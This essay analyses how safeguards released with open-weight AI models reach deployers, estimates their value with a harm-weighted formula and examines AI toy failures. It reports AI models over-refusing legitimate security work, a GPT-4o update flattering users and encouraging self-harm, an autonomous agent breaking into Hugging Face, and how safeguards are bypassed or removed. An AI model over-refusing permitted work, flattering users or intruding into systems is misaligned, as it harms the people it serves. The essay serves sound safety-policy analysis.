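# Who actually uses the safeguards released with AI models, and what that makes them worth

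## Released safeguards and the people who decide whether to use them

Companies that publish AI models often release safeguards with them, such as a version of the model that refuses harmful requests, a filter that checks text on its way in and out, a page of standing instructions, or a hidden mark in whatever the model generates. These safeguards work only if whoever runs the model keeps them in use. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters (the weights). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) placed the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading models that companies keep on their own servers.

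Suppose a developer publishes a chat model and, as a separate download, a filter that flags dangerous requests and replies. Three people download the model. An engineer at a bank is building an assistant for customers, and the bank's compliance staff read the documentation and tell her to install the filter. A hobbyist is building a companion app. He copies the few lines of sample code that start the model, sees that it works, and doesn't install the filter. A fraudster wants to produce large numbers of convincing messages that appear to come from a bank.

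Only the bank has the filter. The hobbyist lacks it only because the sample code didn't download it, while the fraudster knows about it and chooses not to download it. The filter therefore covers one of the three downloaders but probably far less than a third of the harm, since the bank's customers mostly ask about their accounts. All three did get one safeguard automatically, which is the model's training to refuse some requests. The bank and the hobbyist will keep that safeguard unless they damage it by accident, but the fraudster will try to remove it.

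### What developers publish

A checkpoint is one saved, downloadable version of a model's parameters, and developers often publish two for the same model. The base checkpoint has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind. The tuned checkpoint has had further training to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. The two look very similar on a download page. For Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists two identifiers that match except for the word "Instruct" at the end of the tuned one. Meta has since announced a much larger open-weight model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), but the Llama 4 documents show the pieces of a release unusually clearly.

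A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a prompt or a reply safe or unsafe. It can't block anything by itself, so the deployer, meaning whoever runs the main model or builds a product on it, has to write a program that calls the guard, reads the label and acts on it. Meta's Llama Guard 4 can check inputs, outputs or both, according to Nvidia's model catalogue. Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends checking all inputs and outputs, and warns that no single guardrail fits all risks. Each check requires a separate run of the guard model, which uses the deployer's time and computing power.

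A default system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message unless the deployer changes them. Some developers build it into the template that formats each conversation, so that it loads unseen, while others only suggest wording. Not every default prompt protects anyone. Meta's suggested prompt for Llama 4, from the model card reproduced on Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* catalogue page, tells the model to be companionable, not to lecture, and not to refuse prompts about political and social issues. Meta said it wanted to reduce false refusals and preachy phrasing. Even if most deployers keep a default prompt, that is therefore not evidence of safety until someone has read the prompt.

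A watermark is a hidden, machine-detectable signal in generated content. As Bengio and colleagues describe, it can be a pattern in the word choices of a text, the pixels of an image, or the sound wave of a recording. A watermark lets someone with the right detector later recognise the content as machine-made, but it doesn't prevent anyone from generating that content. It therefore works only if one person leaves the signal in and another looks for it.

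### From the developer to the end user

Up to four parties can stand between the developer and the person who reads the reply, and a safeguard can be lost at any of these stages. Developers never release some safeguards at all. OpenAI adds further protections when it serves a model through its own products, but it did not include them when it published the weights of two models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) told developers that in some contexts they would need to add extra safeguards to replicate those protections. OpenAI said it wrote a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems and make their own decisions about keeping them safe.

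A repackager may then compress the model to fit a smaller machine, merge it with another, train it further, or upload it again under a different account. All but the plain copies are derivatives. This step can weaken refusals unintentionally. Even Meta, which supplied its own compressed versions of Llama 4, ran all the tests it reported on the uncompressed 16-bit version, according to the model card in Microsoft's catalogue. Other repackagers remove the refusals on purpose and publish the result as an uncensored model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable safeguards.

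Copying a model unchanged can also lose safeguards. One third party's upload of the Llama 4 Scout base checkpoint repeats Meta's model card text, including the reminder that developers are responsible for testing and for reducing risks in their own deployments. The checkpoint itself has had no safety training.

A downloaded model can also behave differently from the developer's release even when its weights are unchanged. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats the other downloaded parts as a separate software supply chain. An adapter, a small add-on file of trained parameters, can change a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. A tokenizer, which cuts text into units before the model reads it, can alter how dangerous strings are divided. Someone who checks only that the weights match the developer's release will miss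 both kinds of change.

Most people find these files on a model hub, which also shows them how to start. The Hugging Face page for Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, offers ready-made code for two common tools, Transformers and vLLM. Both snippets load Ergo and send it a first message, but neither loads a filter. A hobbyist who follows the instructions on the page gets a working model and no sign that anything is missing.

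A hosting company, which runs the model on its own machines and rents out access, can put protection back. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a filter that is on by default for language models the company runs for customers. The filter covers hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and it acts on text of medium severity or higher. The customer can switch it off when first deploying the model or later. It is also absent if the customer reaches the model through a different programming interface from the one Microsoft expects, unless the customer adds it separately. This last case is the most worrying because customers may lose the filter without deciding to.

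The deployer is the next to decide whether a safeguard is used. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes the people who build AI systems as often the final link in turning safety policy into practice. A deployer can pick the base checkpoint, replace the default system prompt, skip the guard model, or run generation code that adds no watermark. End users, who only type into the finished product, can't do any of this. They can still process the finished content, and Bengio and colleagues report that fairly simple processing can remove or degrade a watermark.

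Fixes also have trouble reaching deployers through the same chain. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A safer version would protect only the deployers who downloaded it.

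### Who chooses and who is bound

The person who chooses a safeguard is often not the person it restrains. Suppose a fraudster opens an account at a bank and asks the bank's assistant to draft a phishing message. The bank's filter checks his request, even though he didn't install it and would switch it off if he could. If he runs the same model on his own computer, he is both deployer and end user, and the filter restrains him only if he chooses to use it.

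The claim that malicious users will just remove a safeguard is therefore true only of those who control the machine the model runs on. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) builds this distinction into a threat model that separates the developer, the deployer, the end user and the person who fine-tunes the model. It also rates twenty ways of governing a model while it runs. Fifteen already have working commercial technology behind them, but they count as ready only where the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, while controls that a platform applies from outside can survive it. The ratings rest on evidence from large commercial providers, and Ansari treats models running on people's own hardware as a gap in their coverage.

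The people who decide whether to use a safeguard also pay for protection that mostly benefits others. The bank bears the cost of running its filter, but the people it protects from phishing may not be its customers. François and colleagues note that where regulation is unsettled, reputation is often the main reason to install safety measures, which gives a bank a strong motive and an anonymous hobbyist hardly any. They add that poor compatibility between safety tools raises the cost of using them, especially for people building with open models, because most closed models come with some filtering built in.

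### Three modes of delivery

How a safeguard arrives determines what happens when the deployer does nothing, which is what busy deployers tend to do.

| Mode of delivery | Example | If the deployer does nothing | How the deployer loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the weights | Refusals in a tuned checkpoint | It works | Downloads the base checkpoint, or alters the model |
| On by default beside the weights | Microsoft's hosted filter; a system prompt built into the conversation template | It works | Changes a setting, or takes another route to the model |
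| Separate download | A guard model such as Llama Guard 4 | It is absent | Never had it |

Whether a safeguard is on by default depends on how it is released. Meta offers Llama Guard as a separate download, but it reports in the Llama 4 card on Microsoft's site that all its reference demos include its protective tools by default. A developer who starts from a demo therefore gets the guard automatically, while one who starts from the bare weights has to add the same guard separately. In the same card, Meta warns that large language models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation". The weights still run in isolation, so the warning has an effect only if deployers read it and act on it.

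OpenAI also released a separate guard model, which it described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* as suited to cases where accurate, explainable labels matter more than speed. A bank might accept the delay, but the maker of a companion app might know about the guard and still not use it because it would slow the conversation.

### Inheritance and robustness

A user inherits a safeguard if it is working when they use the model, whether they chose it, it was on by default, or someone upstream installed it. Robustness is how well the safeguard resists attack once it is in place. A safeguard can be inherited without being robust, or robust without being inherited. Bengio and colleagues cite tests of major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, in which attackers given ten tries used specially written inputs to get past active safeguards about half the time. Even a filter that defeated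 every known attack would not protect the hobbyist's app, because the app doesn't have it.

A working filter may also not cover the relevant harm. Microsoft's default filter has four categories, and none of them is fraud. A fraudster using a model on that service could get phishing messages with the default filter on, without attacking it.

Casper and colleagues write that tools outside the model, such as input and output filters, can be very valuable to release alongside the weights, but are also "trivial for users with access to the model to disable". The filters benefit deployers who want the protection and everyone subject to the filters in those deployers' products. The ease of disabling them matters when someone has the weights and wants the harmful output.

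Safeguards inside the weights take more effort to remove, but Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo them in any model, so a developer can only hope to make removing them difficult. OpenAI planned its release of gpt-oss-120b on that assumption. It fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and concluded that even then the model did not reach the company's "High" capability threshold in those areas, so its argument for release does not depend on the safeguards surviving a determined attacker.

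Casper and colleagues leave filters off their list of open technical problems for open-weight models because filters are so easy to disable, though they grant that measures outside their scope can still be crucial. That makes sense for research on tampering, but it doesn't capture a filter's whole value. François and colleagues argue that debate about open models focuses on people with bad intentions and overlooks casual abuse, premature deployment and well-meaning developers' mistakes, which they think account for many of today's most pressing risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites evidence that well-meaning users can bypass guardrails by accident, often undetected by current evaluations. The hobbyist is well-meaning too. He doesn't want to disable a filter, and he would probably still be running one if it had come switched on with the model.

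## Estimating the harm a released safeguard prevents

The bank, the hobbyist and the fraudster differ in how much harm they are likely to cause and in which safeguards they end up with, and the two differences are related. A count of downloads hides this. A better estimate sorts users into groups, multiplies three numbers for each group and adds up the results:

$$W = \sum_g H_g \times i_g \times e_g$$

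*W* is the harm the safeguard prevents over some period, such as a year. For each group *g*, *H* is the group's expected harm without this safeguard. The inheritance rate, *i*, is the share of the group's use in which the safeguard is working, and *e* is the share of harm it prevents where it is working. The unit of harm can be money, injuries or anything else, as long as it is the same for every group.

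Public health planners already work this way. The Lives Saved Tool, a model of deaths among mothers and young children, takes the coverage of about 70 health interventions as its main input. It uses each one's effectiveness to calculate how many deaths a change in coverage would prevent, as *Overview of the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)* explains.

*H* can be broken down further. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a successful attempt does. It then subtracts the harm that attackers would have done without AI.

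*e* is the easiest number to overestimate. A filter that flags 80% of harmful requests in a test doesn't necessarily prevent 80% of the harm, because people can reword a blocked request until one version gets through. Someone who does this loses only a few minutes, and the filter prevents almost none of the harm.

### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 deployers run the same open-weight model. Of these, 900 are careful and mostly follow the documentation. Another 90 are careless deployers, who intend no harm but omit or break safeguards because of ignorance, haste or cost. The last 10 are deliberate misusers, who want the harmful output and will avoid or remove a safeguard to get it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern.

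The developer is considering two safeguards, a filter offered as a separate download and a tuned checkpoint that people get by default when they download the model. All the numbers below are invented. "Uptake" means the share of deployers for whom the safeguard is working, assuming that deployers within a group use the model equally.

| | Careful | Careless | Misusers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
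| Deployers | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harm from each | 0.1 | 2 | 30 | |
| Total harm | 90 | 180 | 300 | 570 |
| Filter: uptake | 60% | 10% | 0% | 54.9% |
| Filter: harm prevented where it works | 80% | 80% | 80% | |
| **Filter: units prevented** | **43.2** | **14.4** | **0** | **57.6** |
| Tuned checkpoint: uptake | 95% | 85% | 20% | 93.4% |
| Tuned checkpoint: harm prevented where it works | 70% | 70% | 10% | |
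| **Tuned checkpoint: units prevented** | **59.9** | **107.1** | **6.0** | **173.0** |

The filter covers 54.9% of deployers, but they account for only 72 of the 570 units of expected harm. Its harm-weighted coverage, the share of expected harm that arises where the safeguard is working, is therefore 12.6%. The filter stops 80% of that harm, so it prevents 57.6 units, or 10.1% of the total. Multiplying 570 by 54.9% and 80%, without separating the groups, would give about 250 units, more than four times the correct figure.

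The tuned checkpoint is weaker than the filter wherever both are working, yet it prevents about 173 units, or 30.3% of the harm. Most of that reduction comes from the careless deployers, who rarely install anything extra but usually keep what the default download contains.

Now suppose the developer has money to improve the filter. Raising the share of harm it stops from 80% to 95% would prevent another 10.8 units. Raising uptake among careless deployers from 10% to 50%, with no change to the filter, would prevent another 57.6 units and double the filter's value. A benchmark would measure only the improvement to the filter itself.

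If each misuser causes 300 units of harm instead of 30, the total rises to 3,270 and the safeguards prevent a smaller share of it. The filter still prevents 57.6 units, but that is now only 1.8% of the total, and the tuned checkpoint prevents 6.9%. Much of the disagreement about released safeguards is over how much harm each misuser causes. People can agree on how easily an attacker removes a filter and still disagree about its value. Those who expect most of the harm to come from a few capable attackers have good reason to think that neither safeguard helps much, while those who worry more about thousands of badly built products have good reason to think that the safeguards do help.

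### What would have happened anyway

*H* is the harm that would occur without this particular safeguard if users could still adopt others. Without the developer's free filter, a bank might have bought one from another company. In that case the free filter saved the bank money but prevented little or no harm.

Suppose half of the 540 careful deployers who install the filter would otherwise have bought an equally good one. Those 270 firms then contribute nothing to the filter's value, and the estimate falls from 57.6 units to 36. They need to be counted as a separate group. Lowering *H* for all careful deployers wouldn't be enough, because the firms that would have bought a filter are the same ones that took the free one. If the filter they would have bought stops 90% of harm rather than 80%, the free filter increases the harm from these firms by 2.7 units.

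Careless deployers are less likely to have a substitute for the released safeguard, since a hobbyist who never installed a free filter would not have paid for one. More of the value estimated for them is therefore real.

Safeguards from the same developer overlap too. Suppose the developer releases both the tuned checkpoint and the filter, the filter stops 80% of whatever harm the tuned checkpoint leaves, and, within each group, deployers who keep the checkpoint are no more likely than others to install the filter. The filter then prevents about 20 more units of harm, compared with 57.6 when it was the only safeguard. In practice the overlap is probably larger, because deployers with one protection tend to have others. A bank with a filter, for example, probably also has staff who review complaints. Victora, Barros and colleagues (2013), in *How within-country inequalities and co-coverage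 may affect LiST estimates of lives saved*, point out a similar problem in the Lives Saved Tool, which treats a child's chances of getting different health interventions as unrelated, although the same families tend to get several.

Someone who wants harmful output can replace the safeguard or switch to another model. Uncensored models are easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 original repositories and 8,164 redistributions of them. Even a safeguard that nobody could remove would prevent little harm if a fraudster could do the same work with one of those models.

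Activity that escapes in this way is hard to measure for AI, but economists have measured it for adult websites. Since 2023, 25 US states have required such sites to check visitors' ages, and Pornhub, the largest, responded by blocking visitors from most of those states. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 US internet users. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites, 50 were on sites that ignored the laws. Another 30 continued through VPNs, which hide a visitor's location, 10 moved to the sites that ignored the laws, and only 10 disappeared.

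In the formula's terms, the restrictions had coverage of 50% and an effect of 20%. Counting Pornhub's visits by apparent location would have made the effect look far larger, and a developer who counts blocked requests could make the same mistake. The percentages don't carry over to AI. The panel also included only adults, while the laws were meant to protect children, so the 10% fall in hours doesn't show how much harm the laws prevented.

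### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medical researchers distinguish between a treatment's efficacy, which is how well it works under ideal conditions, and its effectiveness, which is how well it works in ordinary use. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* traces the standard definitions to a 1986 paper by Brian Flay, who credited Cochrane with first drawing the distinction in 1971. *Tempering implementation optimism* phrases the two questions as "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?" A guard model's benchmark score measures its efficacy, but its effectiveness also depends on who runs it.

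Research on HIV prevention uses almost the same calculation as multiplying *i* by *e*. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug people take before they are exposed to the virus. *The Connection between the Averted Infections Ratio and the Rate Ratio* models each sexual exposure to HIV separately. With probability *P*, the person has enough of the drug in their body to reduce the risk of infection by a fraction ψ, the drug's efficacy. Otherwise the drug gives no protection. The average risk is then (1 − *P*ψ) times what it would be without the drug, so effectiveness is *P* times ψ. The paper also notes that having the drug in the body makes no difference when there is no risky sex. Similarly, a filter that screens only questions about opening hours adds nothing to *W*.

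*Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues, 2015) shows how much the two measures can differ. The trial randomly assigned 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe to a daily tablet, a daily vaginal gel or a placebo. Earlier trials had found that a daily tablet reduced infections by half or more among people who took it reliably, but none of the drug regimens in this trial significantly reduced infections.

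Blood tests suggested why. The researchers found the drug in only 25% to 30% of the samples from women assigned to take it, and at least half of the women in each drug group never had a positive sample. The women most likely to have it in their blood were over 25, married or mothers of more than one child. In the placebo groups, women like these were also less likely to become infected. So the women at highest risk were the least likely to take the drug, as in the invented example.

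This pattern can also appear inside a group, where the formula misses it. Multiplying a group's harm by its average uptake gives the right answer only if members with the safeguard are as dangerous as members without it. In the invented example, 9 of the 90 careless deployers install the filter. If those 9 are the least careless and cause 0.5 units each instead of 2, the filter prevents 3.6 units in that group, not 14.4. Splitting the group again corrects this, if there is enough data.

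Estimates of the effect *e* can be wrong for a related reason: those who use a safeguard may also be safer in other ways. *Rethinking HIV prevention to prepare for oral PrEP implementation* reports that, in trials where PrEP worked, protection was between 80% and 92% among people who had the drug in their blood. But people who take their tablets may also take fewer risks, and Marrazzo and colleagues could not measure how often the women in their trial were exposed to HIV. Similarly, companies that run a filter probably also build safer products, so comparing their incident record with that of companies without one would overstate the filter's effect.

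The trial also shows that surveys can overstate use. In interviews, the women reported taking 90% of their doses, and counts of returned products suggested 86%. Both figures were about three times the share of blood samples that contained the drug. Deployers who have promised a client or a regulator that they run a filter have a similar reason to say in a survey that they do.

Sorting people into groups doesn't always change the estimate much. Victora and colleagues ran the Lives Saved Tool separately for each fifth of the population by wealth, then compared the total with the usual national estimate. For pneumonia care in 20 countries, the average difference was close to zero, and the difference exceeded 10% in only six. The largest was in Madagascar, where the national estimate was 63% too high because coverage had fallen among the two poorest fifths and risen among the rest. The gaps between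 AI users are probably much wider than those between rich and poor households. In the invented example, one misuser causes as much harm as 300 careful deployers, so an average across users is of little use.

### Costs, and users who leave

*W* measures only the benefit. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) list the drawbacks to weigh against it: false refusals, less useful answers, and delay. They report that guards built on large language models typically run five to ten times slower than simpler classifiers. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they compare, but any deployer can easily check the delay.

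If these costs can be measured in the same units as harm, we can calculate a break-even cost. The filter in the invented example prevents 57.6 units of harm across the 549 deployers that run it, so it is worth running overall if it costs each of them less than about 0.105 units. However, it prevents only 0.08 units at each careful deployer that runs it, compared with 1.6 at each careless one. At a cost of 0.1 units each, it would be a small net loss for the careful deployers and a clear gain for the careless ones, most of which don't have it.

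False refusals can be common in fields where attackers and defenders ask similar questions. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges between language models and student teams in a US competition, where the students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused, deflected or watered down 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a system) and 34.3% for analysing malicious software. Refusals were more common when students told the model that the work was authorised, at 21.8% against 11.6%. The three models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

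The problem remained in July 2026. When an autonomous AI agent broke into the model hub Hugging Face, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it on their own machines. They recommended that other defenders have such a model ready before an incident, but added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

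Experts drew different lessons from the case. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) quotes the technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik, who said that restricting defenders while attackers still have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, thought companies should keep their safeguards but give different users different levels of access. OpenAI did something like this when it added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. This approach works for a hosted model, where the company knows its customers, but not for downloaded weights, because the developer can't check who is running them.

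A security team that moves to a model on its own machines probably adds little harm, because it was already careful. A careless deployer who gets tired of false refusals and switches to an uncensored model is more worrying. Suppose stricter training raises the tuned checkpoint's effect among careless deployers who use it from 70% to 80%, but also drives some of them away. If the share of careless deployers using it falls from 85% to below about 74%, the stricter version prevents less harm in that group than the milder one. A developer who tests only the model would see an improvement either way.

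### When nobody knows the harm

The obvious objection is that nobody knows *H*. There is no register of harm done with open-weight models, and the most feared harms have never happened. Multiplying a guess by two measurements still gives a guess, though the decimal places can make it look more precise than it is.

The objection is right about the totals, but many decisions can be made without them. The tuned checkpoint in the example prevents 66.5% of the careful group's harm, against 48% for the filter. The figures are 59.5% and 8% for careless deployers, and 2% and zero for misusers. The tuned checkpoint prevents a larger share of the harm in every group, so it prevents more harm than the filter whatever the values of *H*.

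Other choices depend only weakly on *H*. When each careless deployer was assumed to cause 2 units of harm, improving the filter's effect to 95% added 10.8 units and raising careless uptake to 50% added 57.6. If nothing else changes, raising uptake remains the better choice as long as each careless deployer causes more than about 0.3 units, or three times as much as a careful one. The misusers' harm doesn't affect the comparison, since none of them run the filter. A developer who is unsure whether a careless deployer causes 0.5 or 8 units of harm can therefore still choose with some confidence, even though the filter's total value could range from 47 to 101 units. The developer would also need to know what each improvement costs, which is usually easier to find out.

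Anterola and colleagues apply the same approach to cyberattacks. They start from an estimate that cybercrime does about 500 billion dollars of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% range from 100 billion to 1 trillion, then ask what would happen if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Under their central assumptions, effective exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under open public access through the developer's servers to keep the added harm below 1 billion dollars a year. The billion-dollar benchmark comes from a California law, which applies it to single incidents rather than yearly totals.

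They call the 1.5% illustrative because it varies with the damage estimate and with their assumptions about how each form of release changes exposure. But public access would exceed the benchmark across the whole range of damage estimates. They give no number for biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin to support one. They also argue that the decisive question is whether safeguards reduce access for the kinds of attacker who cause most of the harm. For open weights, that depends on the values of *i* and *e* among misusers, which are both likely to be low.

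Break-even values can also show when a safeguard doesn't affect the decision to release a model. Suppose the developer in the invented example values the benefits of release at 1,000 units and will release the model only if the expected harm is lower. With no safeguards, the careful and careless deployers together cause 270 units of harm, so release is acceptable as long as each misuser causes less than 73. With the tuned checkpoint as the default, that limit rises to about 92. If plausible estimates of the harm each misuser causes run from 30 to 300, the safeguard changes the decision only if the true figure is between 73 and 92. Outside that range, the decision depends on what the model can do for someone who has removed the safeguard. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss-120b.

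## Telling careless deployment from deliberate misuse

The right remedy for a missing filter depends on whether the deployer overlooked it or didn't want it. In most cases, we can tell which by asking whether the deployer would have kept the filter if it had been free and on by default. The hobbyist with the companion app would have kept it, but the fraudster would have switched it off, because a working filter would block the fraud he downloaded the model to commit.

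"Cost" here includes money, delay, setup work and mistaken refusals of requests that the safeguard was never meant to block. The Hugging Face staff who turned to an open-weight model in July 2026 did so because commercial safeguards were blocking legitimate work, and they would have had no reason to avoid a safeguard that could distinguish them from attackers. But cost can't include blocking the requests that the safeguard is meant to block. If it did, the fraudster would pass the test too, since he would keep a filter that let his phishing messages through.

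Nobody can observe the answer directly, because the question is about something that didn't happen. But there is often good evidence, such as what the deployer did with a safeguard that was on by default, or whether they fixed a problem once someone pointed it out.

The test identifies the remedy, not the degree of blame. Better defaults and cheaper safeguards would help with a company that sells a dangerous product without bothering to check it, but they do little about someone who doesn't want the safeguard at all. The company may still deserve more blame than a teenager who removes a model's refusals out of curiosity.

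### Talking toys

Some of the best-documented failures by careless deployers involve children's toys. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four toys with built-in chatbots and could fully test three. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the worst, FoloToy's $99 teddy bear Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The bear told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In conversations lasting up to an hour, it also discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself.

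GPT-4o's own safety training made the bear slightly safer. Early in a conversation, the bear tended to give some information about a mature topic and then change the subject. But it lacked a check suited to children that kept working as the conversation went on.

FoloToy could have supplied that check, since its competitors had done better. Curio's toy rocket, also priced at $99, refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. The Miko 3 robot usually kept no memory of earlier prompts, so a conversation couldn't drift towards a forbidden topic. FoloToy also let owners switch Kumma to other models, and with one from the French company Mistral, the bear explained in detail how to light a match. A filter on everything the bear said would have worked whichever model the owner chose, unlike GPT-4o's own refusals.

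OpenAI could have supplied a check too. It told PIRG that its policies require companies using its models to "keep minors safe", and that it gives those companies some tools for detecting harmful content. PIRG couldn't establish whether companies have to use the tools. If they don't, they can skip them, just as they can skip a guard model offered as a separate download.

FoloToy's later behaviour suggests that it was careless. OpenAI suspended the company for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. When PIRG tested Kumma again a year later, the bear this time cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy may have acted only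 to save its business, but a company that will pay for a safeguard under pressure would presumably have kept one that was free.

The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, is a harder case. It gave PIRG's researchers sexually explicit answers in 2025. In December of that year, Alilo said it was carrying out a rigorous review, but in 2026 the bunny gave explicit answers again and told researchers where to find bleach and knives. A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs behaved similarly. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations continued.

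Alilo still counts as a careless deployer, because explicit answers don't help anyone sell a toy for three-year-olds. But the bunny had some kind of guardrails and they failed, so the problem lay more in the filter's effect, *e*, than in the inheritance rate. A deployer can be careless by installing a filter and never testing it the way children will use the toy.

Some sellers probably knew what they were doing. Child-safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, and Daily Voice reports that many listings promoted toys for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. If the sellers chose those ages to escape rules for children's products, they knew about the rules. Even so, they would probably have kept a free filter that was on by default, since it wouldn't have lost them any sales. They deserve little sympathy, but they count as careless deployers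 under the test.

These tests show that the safeguards can fail, but they don't establish how often that happens with real children. PIRG campaigns against AI toys, and its researchers are adults who sometimes pressed a subject persistently. Murray and colleagues think a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. They also found that the toys answered the same question differently on different occasions.

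Retailers can also supply a missing check. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that by early December 2026 Amazon had removed many AI toys and was requiring brands to get approval before selling them. The measure was blunt, since it removed toys from Curio and Miko, whose guardrails had held up better than Kumma's in 2025, and left a few other AI toys on sale. It could still work on careless companies, because a toymaker that wants to sell through Amazon now has a reason to find out what its toy says.

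### Safety as another company's job

One explanation for why a toymaker would not check comes from interviews with engineers who work on AI components and services, which David Widder and Dawn Nafus published in 2023. As *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes them, dividing AI into modules encourages people to take responsibility only for the parts they directly control, and potentially to ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. If OpenAI is responsible only for the model and FoloToy only for the bear, it is easy for nobody to test an hour-long conversation between the bear and a child.

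Earlier interviews suggest that developers also pass responsibility on to their customers. The developers interviewed in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) said they wanted to prevent harm, but they ultimately left the main responsibility with their users. They thought of responsibility mostly in terms of money, customer relations and the law, and of harm mainly as physical harm to people. One interviewee, who worked on healthcare AI, felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. The interviews predate today's chatbots, but a similar attitude could explain some of the toys, since a developer who thinks of harm as physical injury would check for loose parts and hot batteries before considering what a toy might say.

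*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another part of the chain. The analysis is theoretical, so it can't show how common this attitude is, but the toy industry fits the description well. OpenAI's policies make the toymaker responsible for protecting children, while the toymaker uses a model that OpenAI has already trained to be safe.

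Deployers may also not know about a risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons. Suppliers may keep what they know about a risk confidential, or may not realise they have created one, and some risks appear only when someone combines components from different suppliers. Putting a chatbot for adults inside a teddy bear creates this last kind of risk.

Confidentiality is a poor excuse in Kumma's case, though. In August 2025, about three months before PIRG published its tests, OpenAI said publicly that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long ones. PIRG had also seen safeguards weaken in this way when it tested chatbot "therapists" on Character.AI, so the problem isn't limited to toys.

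Someone who thinks filtering is another company's job doesn't object to filters, so they will leave one running if it is already there, but they won't look for one to install. If this attitude is widespread, careless deployers should have high inheritance rates for safeguards on by default and low rates for separate downloads, as the invented example assumed. The interviews make that assumption more plausible, but they don't measure what anyone installed.

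A supplier can challenge a careless attitude by asking developers about their product. Futurism's *Model Behavior* describes how PIRG signed up for developer access with five AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. Someone with bad intentions would lie when asked questions like Anthropic's, but a careless toymaker would probably answer honestly, and the company could then explain what a children's toy needs.

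Nobody asks such questions of people who download open weights. OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because FoloToy's bear depended on OpenAI's servers. If FoloToy had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, the model's developer would have had no access to cut off and might never have learned that the bear existed.

### People who remove refusals

The makers of uncensored models remove safeguards deliberately. The refusals in a tuned checkpoint are free and already switched on, and removing them takes some effort. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security firm 10a Labs, is the source of the earlier figures of 3,471 originals and 8,164 redistributions, which are compressed copies that run on ordinary computers.

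To find them, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 43 telltale terms and 12 that were more ambiguous, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5 then sorted the resulting 17,727 repositories and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked its decisions against human judgements, so the error rate is unknown. The search also misses private models and those whose makers don't advertise what they have done. 10a Labs is a security firm, so it has some interest in finding a large threat, although it has published its counts and listed these weaknesses.

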